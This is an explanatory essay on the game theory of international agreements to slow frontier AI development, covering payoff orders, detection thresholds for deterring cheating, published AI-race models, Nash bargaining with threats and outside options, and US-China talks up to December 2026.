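# Stability of international agreements on frontier AI development when unilateral payoffs shift

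## What keeps an agreement to limit AI in force when no one can enforce it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. A few companies build them, and the leading ones are in the United States and China. Both governments want the economic and military strength that such systems may bring. Many researchers and some heads of these companies fear that misuse, or systems that people can no longer control, could cause a catastrophe. One proposed answer is an international agreement in which countries promise to build less capable systems than they could, or to build them more slowly.

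Each country wants the others to keep to the agreement, but no higher authority can enforce it. The agreement therefore lasts only while every party expects to gain more by complying than by leaving or cheating. Those expectations change as training gets cheaper, models get stronger and rivals catch up.

### Caps, pauses and verification

A cap on AI development usually limits either the computing power ("compute") that a developer uses to train a system or the capability that the finished system shows in tests. Compute is fairly visible, since large training runs need many specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of electricity. But developers can reach the same capability with less compute as methods improve (algorithmic progress), so a fixed compute cap permits stronger systems every year. A capability cap limits what people actually worry about, but somebody has to test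 for that capability, and the developer may already have trained the system by then.

A pause is an agreed halt to making frontier systems more capable, for a set time or until the parties meet some condition. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. Both stop research that makes AI more capable but continue safety research. The leader keeps its initial lead, so neither side loses ground to the other. The halt does not cover chips, which both countries continue to accumulate.

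A verification regime consists of the declarations, inspections and technical checks that parties use to confirm that others comply with an agreement, but it does not impose limits itself. Gan's example is Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in the audited sites. Inspections test whether a country's declarations are accurate, but undeclared sites are harder to check because inspectors must first learn that they exist.

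### Why the parties must want to keep it

No authority can enforce an agreement between the United States and China the way a national court, backed by police, can enforce a contract. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but both countries can veto them. A treaty can specify penalties, but some party has to choose to impose them and accept the resulting losses, and the offender can withdraw.

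An agreement between such rivals must be self-enforcing, meaning that every party prefers to keep it even without an outside enforcer. Gan takes this requirement from Barrett's 2003 work on environmental treaties. Such an agreement does not require goodwill. Schelling and Halperin, whom Gan also cites, defined arms control in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies.

The requirement has two parts that are easily confused. The participation condition is that a country does better inside the agreement than with no agreement, when everyone races. The compliance condition is that a country inside the agreement does better by keeping it than by cheating while the others comply. Cheating while the others comply is far more attractive than a race among all of them, so a government can sincerely prefer a treaty to a race and still have good reason to violate the treaty once its rival has signed.

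### The four payoffs

A small example makes the two conditions exact. Countries A and B each choose whether to hold back or to advance. There are four possible results for each of them:

- The cooperation payoff, C, is what a country gets when all parties comply.
- The breakout payoff, T, is what it gets when it advances while its rival complies and does not respond in time. A breakout is a secret or open advance beyond the agreed limit that aims at a lead.
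- The race payoff, R, is what it gets when all advance. With no deal both countries race, so R is also what a refusal to sign brings.
- The waiting payoff, S, is what it gets when it holds back while its rival advances.

The running example is (C, T, R, S) = (2.5, 3.2, 1.0, 0.6), the same for both countries. The numbers come from Gan's paper of November 2026. Gan chose them for illustration and did not estimate them. They combine assumed values for survival, control over the technology and cost, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival or control. The units have no meaning. Only the order of the four numbers, and the way the conclusions change when one of them moves, might carry over to the real world. Each cell below gives A's payoff first.

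| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either country can raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 by advancing. The outcomes in which only one country advances are not equilibria either, because the other can raise its payoff from 0.6 to 1.0 by advancing too. The only equilibrium is for both to advance, since a country that stopped on its own would drop from 1.0 to 0.6. Both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 2.5 each.

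With payoffs ordered T > C > R > S, this game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country has two motives to advance. If its rival holds back, it is tempted by a gain of 0.7 (3.2 minus 2.5), and if its rival advances, it can protect itself by advancing too, which gains it 0.4 (1.0 minus 0.6). Even a country with no wish to dominate anybody has the second motive. Signing a treaty changes none of the four payoffs, so a bare promise to hold back is worth very little in this game.

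The order of the payoffs is open to dispute. A government that thinks advanced AI carries little danger may rank R above C, which leaves it no reason to sign an agreement. A government that expects the winner of a race to lose control of its own systems would put T much lower than Gan does, which would produce a different game.

### When mutual restraint is also an equilibrium

If T falls from 3.2 to 2.0 and the other three payoffs don't change, a country whose rival holds back gets 2.5 from holding back and 2.0 from advancing. Mutual restraint then becomes a Nash equilibrium. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, because a country that holds back alone gets 0.6 instead of 1.0.

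This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare. A country no longer gains by advancing while the other holds back, but it still does better to advance if the other does. Its best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is then worth 2.5*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) to A, and advancing is worth 2.0*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*). Holding back is better for A if *p* exceeds 4/9, or about 44%.

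The margin between C and T matters even when C is larger. With T at 2.4, mutual restraint is still an equilibrium, but A now has to be more than 80% sure that B will hold back before it does so itself. An agreement can therefore become fragile well before breakout yields more than compliance.

Lowering T by assumption is easy on paper. In practice a treaty would have to do it through detection. Let *q* be the chance that the rival discovers a breakout in time to answer it. If the rival then resumes its own programme, the cheating country ends up in the race it could have had anyway and gets R. Cheating is worth (1 − *q*)T + *q*R on average, and the compliance condition requires this to be no more than C. Rearranged, the condition is

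*q* ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

In the running example that is 0.7 divided by 2.2, or about 32%. The figure is this low because cheating loses 1.5 relative to compliance if the rival detects it and gains only 0.7 if the rival does not.

At a 50% chance of detection, the average value of a breakout drops from 3.2 to 2.1, below C. The average value for the country that holds back rises from 0.6 to 0.8, because half the time it finds out early enough to rejoin the race. Monitoring therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which A needs to be only one-third sure that B will hold back. Gan stresses that mutual racing is still an equilibrium, so good monitoring makes a stable agreement possible but does not guarantee one.

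Monitoring also costs money, which affects whether countries join. If each country pays *k* for inspections, joining is worth C − *k*, which must be at least R for the country to join. Neither country in the example would pay more than 1.5. Gan shows more generally that an agreement can hold only if each country's gain from joining at least covers the price of enough inspections to make cheating unattractive. Strengthening a verification regime that is too weak to deter cheating can therefore make the agreement too expensive to join.

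### What can shift

Four things in this account can change after the parties sign: the value of breaking out, the value of racing, the value of complying, and the chance and speed of detection. The table shows how changes in the first three affect the running example. The shifted values are arbitrary and meant only to show direction and rough size.

| Change | Gain from joining (C − R) | Detection chance that deters cheating |
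|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 32% |
| T rises from 3.2 to 4.0 | 1.5 | 50% |
| R rises from 1.0 to 1.6 | 0.9 | 44% |
| C falls from 2.5 to 2.0 | 1.0 | 55% |

The value of breaking out, T, rises when a short lead buys more. One way this could happen is if AI speeds up AI research, so that a lead of a few months compounds. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the American developer OpenAI, warned in November 2026 that this could start as soon as 2027, Business Standard reported. A higher T doesn't change the gain from joining, so governments would keep praising the treaty even as its once-adequate inspection system became inadequate.

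The value of racing, R, enters both conditions. When R rises, a country gains less by joining and has less to fear from being caught cheating, since the penalty is a return to the race. Growing fear of the race lowers R, which strengthens the incentives both to join and to comply. However, if one country pulls ahead, it expects more from a race while its rival expects less, and dissatisfaction on either side is enough to end a two-country agreement.

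Compliance loses value when the benefits a country forgoes grow, when inspections become more expensive, or when a third country advances outside the agreement. But Gan finds that cooperation is worth more, and breakout is less attractive, if both sides use a pause for safety research and can verify that the other is doing the same.

A violation that needs fewer chips is harder to detect, which lowers *q*. Detection must also come within the response window, the time in which a country can still answer a rival's breakout before it loses its position. If the window is six months, inspectors who find every violation but take ten months to do so deter nobody. The window can also shrink even when inspectors work as well as before.

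All of these are governments' expectations, which can be wrong. A surprising test result or a mistaken intelligence estimate may lead one leader to expect a higher T, even if what a breakout would actually bring hasn't changed. This affects the agreement in the same way as a real increase in T.

### The position at the start of December 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify.

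On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. His remarks, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), did not include a commitment to slow development. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no written statement that included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

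Companies have gone further than governments, at least in what they say. On 22 November Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He did not specify a level or a date. OpenAI took up the idea on 30 November. It had paused training of its most capable models in September, Anews reported, and it cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. This is the same complaint about S that a country might make.

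On the same day, Dario Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei, who heads OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wants American legislation to slow development, and he wants the US to coordinate with China while keeping export controls. He prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, but doesn't say where the thresholds should be set.

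None of these understandings or proposals binds either country to a limit on what it may build. As of 3 December, Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, and tensions over technology remained unresolved, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

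## When does a country gain more from mutual restraint than from racing?

Gan assumed the four payoffs in the running example. Other researchers derive such payoffs from more basic quantities: what the winner of a race gains, how likely each country is to win, and how likely the race is to end in a catastrophe that harms everyone. Most of their models are one-shot, meaning each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, and cannot retaliate afterwards. That is unrealistic, but it lets us see exactly when restraint becomes better for a country than racing.

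### Skimping on safety in order to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) began this line of work. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

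A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is low, all teams have similar skill, so a team that drops its precautions can overtake almost any other.

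In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n* among *n* equal teams. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), and teams choose complete safety if that number exceeds 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there is more enmity (a higher *e*) or when there are more teams.

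Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know more. With μ = 2 and maximum enmity, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when cutting precautions is worth the risk. A team cuts them when it knows it is weak, or when it leads and sees a rival close behind. More teams usually add to the danger too. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal (μ = 10), the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team rarely beats four others.

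The model's weak point is its assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so a team has less reason to cut corners when it cannot be sure how much doing so will help.

### How much a small lead decides

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. In its two-country version, the country with the higher score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two scores and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A gap of 0.1 gives the country ahead a 52% chance of winning at *m* = 1, 62% at *m* = 5 and 88% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the higher score always wins.

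For most parameter values, a more decisive race is more dangerous, because the same cut in precautions raises the chance of winning by more. Countries that can see each other's capabilities compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate, open knowledge is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches about 6, so the warning about too much information holds only where a small lead nearly decides who wins.

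The paper uses the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of private information. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles fast. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper has only one historical case for each combination of information and gap, and each was picked with the model in mind, so the cases don't test the model.

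Nobody can measure *m*, as Emery-Xu and colleagues concede. They suggest looking instead at how sure the participants are of the technical route. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and American spending on the bomb rose steeply. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities would reassure rivals early on and alarm them later. That alarm arises between countries that are free to race. Inspections under a late agreement would also make capabilities more visible, but the parties could use what they see to decide whether to keep holding back, which a one-shot race rules out.

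### The cost at which a moratorium pays

In both of these models the countries choose how carefully to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a country would rather stop. Their preprint, which has not gone through peer review, concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose to pause or to race. The outcome depends on five quantities:

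- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is the inverse of decisiveness. If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*.
- The catastrophe cost, *L*, is what both countries suffer if the winner loses control of its system, relative to the value of a safe win. (The paper's own symbol is C, which already stands for the cooperation payoff.)
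- The safety level, *s*, is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

A country that races against a paused rival multiplies its odds of winning by exp(*B*), where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. *P*′ is the frontrunner's chance of winning after this boost.

Suppose the laggard pauses. If the frontrunner pauses as well, it expects

*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *W*).

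If it races, it expects

*P*′[*s* − (1 − *s*)*L*] + (1 − *P*′)(1 − *W*).

Subtracting the second expression from the first shows that pausing is at least as good when

*P*′(1 − *s*)(1 + *L*) ≥ (*P*′ − *P*)*W*.

On the right is the benefit of racing, the extra chance of winning times the advantage of the winner. On the left is the chance that the frontrunner wins and then loses control, times what it loses in that event: the prize of 1 that it would otherwise have had, plus *L*. Dividing by *P*′(1 − *s*), and using the fact that 1 − *P*/*P*′ equals (1 − *P*)(1 − exp(−*B*)), gives the frontrunner's cooperation threshold:

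*L* ≥ *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − exp(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1.

The laggard's cooperation threshold has the same form, with the laggard's smaller chance of winning in place of *P*. It is higher than the frontrunner's because a country that would probably lose a careful race has more to gain from speed. The other two thresholds are the costs at which the frontrunner and the laggard would each pause even if the other were racing. With the paper's values, each country's threshold for pausing alone is higher than its cooperation threshold, and the laggard's is again higher than the frontrunner's.

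For two equally capable countries with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.2, the cooperation threshold is 0.76 for both. The table gives the four payoffs of the running example for three values of *L*. A country will pause only if it is sure enough that the other will too, and the last row gives how sure it must be.

| | *L* = 0.7 | *L* = 0.8 | *L* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
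| Race alone (T) | 0.506 | 0.496 | 0.424 |
| Both race (R) | 0.320 | 0.305 | 0.200 |
| Pause alone (S) | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.168 |
| Confidence needed | Never enough | 94% | 30% |

When *L* rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. This slight increase in fear makes a mutual moratorium an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because each country must be almost certain that the other will pause. Moderate trust is enough only once *L* reaches about 1.5, and above about 2.2 each country pauses whatever the other does.

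A small change in the lead can have a similar effect on one country. With *L* still at 0.7, a lead of 0.05 makes the frontrunner 56% likely to win if both countries pause. Its threshold falls to 0.54, so it would now join a moratorium, but the laggard would not because its threshold rises to 0.98. A clearer route also raises the threshold. If σ halves to 0.1, the threshold for equal countries doubles to about 1.6.

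Moving the zero point from total defeat to catastrophe turns Roussel and colleagues' payoffs into those of Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity *e* = *W*/(1 + *L*). For example, a country with *W* = 1 and *L* = 1 has an enmity of 0.5. The freedom to set *L* above 1 is therefore less of a departure from the earlier model than Roussel and colleagues suggest. Their model does differ in making countries choose between pausing and racing, with no intermediate option.

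The best objection to the model is that its paused countries haven't really stopped. In the model, a paused country's system is perfectly safe, somebody still wins safely after a mutual pause, and a country that pauses alone at parity keeps a 32% chance of winning. A country that had really stopped would have almost no chance against a racer. If the racer always wins, the threshold at parity rises from 0.76 to 2.3. This weakens the result, but mutual restraint is still an equilibrium if fear is large enough.

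The model's assumption that a country gains speed only by accepting risk is more troublesome. If racing gave the same speed advantage but carried a 5% risk, the threshold would be 4.3. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% figure on surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, but such surveys don't establish how much of the danger a pause would remove.

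*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, claims only that a moratorium need not conflict with self-interest. It accepts that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks.

### The RAND model and the source of the disagreement

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American policy research organisation RAND, sound more pessimistic in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Two identical countries, with the same information and the same view of the benefits and risks, choose between baseline development and accelerated development, which gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country reaches AGI first. Each has a 50%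 chance if both make the same choice, but a country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. Coming first is worth *g* more than coming second. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*.

If its rival stays at the baseline, a country that accelerates has an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)*g* at a cost of *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when the gain is greater than the cost. When the cost is greater, they are in a stag hunt, which RAND calls a coordination game.

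Up to this point, RAND's model agrees with that of Roussel and colleagues, who also compare the extra chance of the prize with the expected loss. The two models differ when the rival accelerates. In RAND's model, both countries then incur *c* whatever the other country does, so a country that also accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)*g* without adding to its losses. It therefore never holds back alone, however much it fears a catastrophe, whereas in the moratorium model it does so once *L* passes 2.2.

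The two models reach different results because they make different assumptions about who can cause a catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues count the full harm as soon as one country accelerates. Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner's system can do harm, so a country that pauses alone at parity cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 10%, because it may still win and its system would then be safe. The Roussel model fits a loss of control over the first ASI. The Abraham model fits dangers that one reckless country can bring on regardless of who finishes first, such as a war between great powers or the misuse of AI to make weapons.

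In an extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues consider cases between these assumptions, where the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. The more the loser contributes to the danger, the less either country invests in safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own investment.

The most serious objection to RAND's model is that it treats *c* and *g* as independent. AI that gives its owner an overwhelming lead is probably also the hardest to control. Abraham and colleagues list this among their limitations. Their inequality holds for any pair of values, but they don't explain how those values change together as AI improves.

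### Stronger systems raise both the prize and the danger

People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if this is true, a race would be extremely dangerous, because rivals might go to war to prevent the advantage and developers might lose control of the system. They conclude that countries face a "trust dilemma", which has the structure of a stag hunt.

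Whether the conclusion follows depends on which effect grows faster. In the running example, suppose stronger systems add 0.5 to the value of advancing alone but, because they are more dangerous, subtract some amount from every outcome in which somebody advances. The sizes are again arbitrary.

| Change | T | R | Gain from joining (C − R) | Detection chance that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
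| None | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 32% |
| Larger prize, no added danger | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 44% |
| Larger prize, added danger of 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 26% |
| Larger prize, added danger of 1.3 | 2.4 | −0.3 | 2.8 | None needed |

An increase in danger of about 0.34, which is less than the increase in the prize, is enough to keep the required detection chance at 32%, because a country caught cheating now falls back into a worse race. With any smaller increase in danger, joining and cheating both become more attractive.

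The order in which governments notice the two effects also matters. Commercial and military gains show up in budgets and on battlefields, while the risk of losing control may stay a matter of expert opinion until something goes wrong. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, citing a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatories, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park. This evidence shows that people worry more than they did, but *L* is a ratio, and the value a government places on the prize may have grown just as fast.

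The prize may also be smaller than the racers think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that it is not obvious the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers. In the moratorium model, for equal countries with σ = 0.2, once *W* is below 0.57, neither would race against a paused rival even if *L* were zero, because a 15% chance of ruining its own victory would be enough to deter it.

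One reader of *The Selfish Moratorium* objected that China is not in this race and mainly wants cheap models and industrial uses. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence of a similar difference in emphasis. If the difference is real, China's *W* is low and China would be easier to bring into a pause than Americans tend to assume. But its priorities could change once a stronger system showed how much there was to gain from winning.

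### Why a leader may stop when a follower won't

A country with a comfortable lead gains little from extra speed. In the moratorium model with *L* set at 1, a frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 wins 73% of the time if both countries make the same choice. If the laggard races, the frontrunner's expected payoff is 0.50 if it pauses and 0.47 if it races, so it pauses, although its chance of winning drops to 56%. The laggard's expected payoff is 0.27 if it pauses too and 0.31 if it races, so it races. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". It arises even though both countries believe a catastrophe would be equally bad.

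Countries that are behind in a race are not always the ones that take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when countries deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up. Hostility makes a gap dangerous, because a country that can accept its rival's success has no need to take risks to prevent it.

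*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which two players chose each round between a safe step and an unsafe one that took them 1.5 times as far and had a higher immediate payoff. The player who was ahead at the end won a large prize. The finding that falling behind drives unsafe development fits the models. However, only players who won or tied for first place risked a setback, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people behave when a loser suffers from the winner's disaster.

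The main one-shot results still hold when players can respond to each other, which addresses the objection that leaders in these models stop only because they never see what the follower does next. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed at any moment. Of the two outcomes, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, only restraint is when the risk is high, and both are possible in between. In the equilibrium with restraint, the leader stops at a chosen distance past the safe level and waits, while the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up. Fudenberg and Koh think their findings might also apply to the United States and China, but they have modelled only firms.

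### When governments disagree about the danger

RAND's model rules out disagreement about the cost of catastrophe, *L*, and Roussel and colleagues leave it for later work, but their thresholds still show its effect. In the earlier example, two equal countries each join a pause if *L* is above 0.76 and pause alone if it is above 2.2. Now country A puts *L* at 1.2 and country B puts it at 0.6. The average, 0.9, would be enough for a joint pause if both held that view. But B races whatever A does, and A, knowing this, races too. A would pause alone only if its estimate were above 2.2, and then B, which takes the danger less seriously, would win about two times in three.

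Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a related result for countries that differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. A cautious country takes fewer precautions when its rival is careless than when its rival is also cautious. They assume that democracies care more than autocracies, which is debatable, but the mechanism does not depend on that assumption.

A government also has to guess what its rival believes. If country A has *L* at 0.8, it needs to be 94% sure that country B will pause, so it will keep racing if it sees even a 10% chance that B takes the danger lightly. A's warnings do little to change B's mind or remove A's suspicion, because A wants B to stop whether or not the danger is real. Test results that B can reproduce would be more persuasive, but they could also be reassuring, and then A would lose its reason to stop.

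## How does a better alternative to the deal change its terms?

In the one-shot models, a country can only accept or refuse a given pause, but negotiators can also change what the pause is worth to each side, for instance by letting the leader keep more of its lead or having one country pay the other. A country that would do fairly well in a race may then still sign, though it will want more than an equal share. How much more depends on what it would get without a deal and whether it must end the talks to get it.

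### Splitting the surplus

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how two people who can gain by cooperating will divide the gain. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally good at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He then listed conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet. No other available agreement should be better for both. Two people in identical positions should get the same. And if they would settle on a certain outcome when many are available, they should still settle on it after some of the others drop out. Utility also has no natural unit or zero, so the choice of scale shouldn't matter. Only one outcome satisfies all of this, and it maximises the product of the two gains:

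(A's payoff from the deal − A's disagreement payoff) × (B's payoff from the deal − B's disagreement payoff).

The formula is simpler if the parties can pay each other in something both value equally, such as money. The total is then fixed, so the product of the two gains is largest when they are equal, and each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus.

In the running example, mutual restraint gives the two countries 2.5 each, or 5 in total. Each has a disagreement payoff of 1, so the surplus is 3. Each gets half of this on top of its disagreement payoff, or 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Now suppose A's disagreement payoff rises while B's stays at 1.

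| A's disagreement payoff | Surplus | A gets | B gets | Detection chance that deters B from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 32% |
| 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 55% |
| 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 77% |
| 4.2 | None | No deal | No deal | – |

Each extra unit that A could get without a deal moves half a unit from B to A. Once A's disagreement payoff passes 4, the two disagreement payoffs add up to more than 5, and no division can satisfy both countries.

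The last column applies the compliance condition to B, whose breakout payoff is still 3.2. B would sign for 1.5, because racing gives it only 1. But the less B gets from the agreement, the more it gains by cheating. If inspectors have only a 50% chance of catching a breakout in time, B needs at least 2.1 to comply. That leaves at most 2.9 for A, which can get 3 by racing, so the countries cannot reach a deal that both would keep, even though there is a surplus of 1 to share.

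In a race for position, much of what one country gains the other loses. If A pulls ahead, raising its disagreement payoff to 1.5 and lowering B's to 0.5, the surplus is still 3 and the split becomes 3.0 and 2.0. A widening lead can therefore change the terms substantially without making agreement impossible. The agreement is in more danger if A comes to expect more from a race and B does not expect less, as might happen when A's government stops believing that racing is risky.

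A government that fears the race more gets worse terms. Suppose A decides that the race is so dangerous that its payoff from racing is 0, while B still puts its own at 1. The surplus grows to 4, but A now gets only 2.0 and B gets 3.0. A therefore has a reason to hide its worry, which makes it even harder to persuade B that the danger is real.

### Investing in the alternative before the talks

Nash's first model applies to people who cannot affect each other without consent. Rival countries plainly can, and Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to cover threats. Each party first commits itself to what it will do if the talks fail. These threats determine the disagreement payoffs, and the parties then divide the surplus as before. Rearranging the earlier formula shows what each party should threaten:

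A's share = ½ × (total + A's disagreement payoff − B's disagreement payoff).

A wants to maximize its own disagreement payoff minus B's, and B wants to minimize that difference. A can therefore gain by threatening something that hurts A, provided that it hurts B more. When the parties can pay each other, this conclusion doesn't depend on the details of Nash's set-up. Kalai and Kalai show in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited* that all the major theories of bargaining with chosen threats give the same answer in that case.

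If the countries have only the two actions of the running example, both threaten to advance. If B threatens to hold back, threatening to advance puts A 2.6 ahead (3.2 minus 0.6), and if B threatens to advance, the same threat keeps A from falling 2.6 behind. The disagreement payoffs are then 1 each, as before, so the split is equal.

Countries can also spend money on a better threat. Suppose that before the talks each can spend 0.3 on data centres that would raise its own race payoff from 1 to 2.

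- If only A invests, it gets a share of 3.0, or 2.7 after the cost.
- If only B invests, A gets 2.0.
- If both invest, the split is equal again, and each gets 2.5 minus 0.3, or 2.2.

Investing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so the prospect of talks can speed up the race that the talks are meant to stop. Each country ends up with 2.2 instead of the 2.5 it could have had, a prisoner's dilemma that arises before negotiations start. The build-up also cuts the surplus from 3 to 1, so a smaller shock could later end the agreement.

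That result depends on how the new data centres affect the race. If they just weaken the rival's position, the two investments cancel out and the countries lose only the money they spent. If they make the race more dangerous, both countries' payoffs from racing may fall, which would increase the surplus from a deal.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, point out that the theory means little unless each party is committed to carrying out its threat if the talks fail. A threat to race is easy to believe, because both countries would want to race without a deal anyway. It is harder to believe that a government would cut off trade at great cost to itself after the talks had already failed. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when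 the parties deal with each other repeatedly. But they study parties who can sign contracts, and Nash likewise assumed that the parties could enforce the final agreement, which the United States and China cannot do.

### Racing during the talks or leaving them

So far, A has been able to use its alternative for as long as there was no deal, including during the talks. Alternatives that a country can use only by ending the talks affect the terms differently. Examples are a separate arrangement with its allies or a crash programme that would leave nothing to negotiate about.

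Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied bargainers who take turns making offers. In one version of their model, the parties settle because they prefer an earlier agreement, and in the other because the talks might break down at any moment. As these pressures become very small, the outcome in both versions approaches Nash's solution, but with different disagreement payoffs. These are what the parties get during an impasse in the first version and what they get after a breakdown in the second.

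By contrast, an outside option, which a bargainer can take only by walking away, changes the split only if it is worth more than the bargainer would get from the deal anyway. If A can expect 2.5 from a deal, B has no reason to fear that A will leave for something worth 2. If A's option is worth more than 2.5, B must match it but need not offer more. In the table below, each country gets 1 during an impasse, except where A's alternative replaces that payoff. Each cell gives A's share first.

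| Value of A's alternative | A gets it while the talks continue | A must end the talks to get it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0, 2.0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.5, 1.5 | 3.0, 2.0 |
| 4.2 | No deal | No deal |

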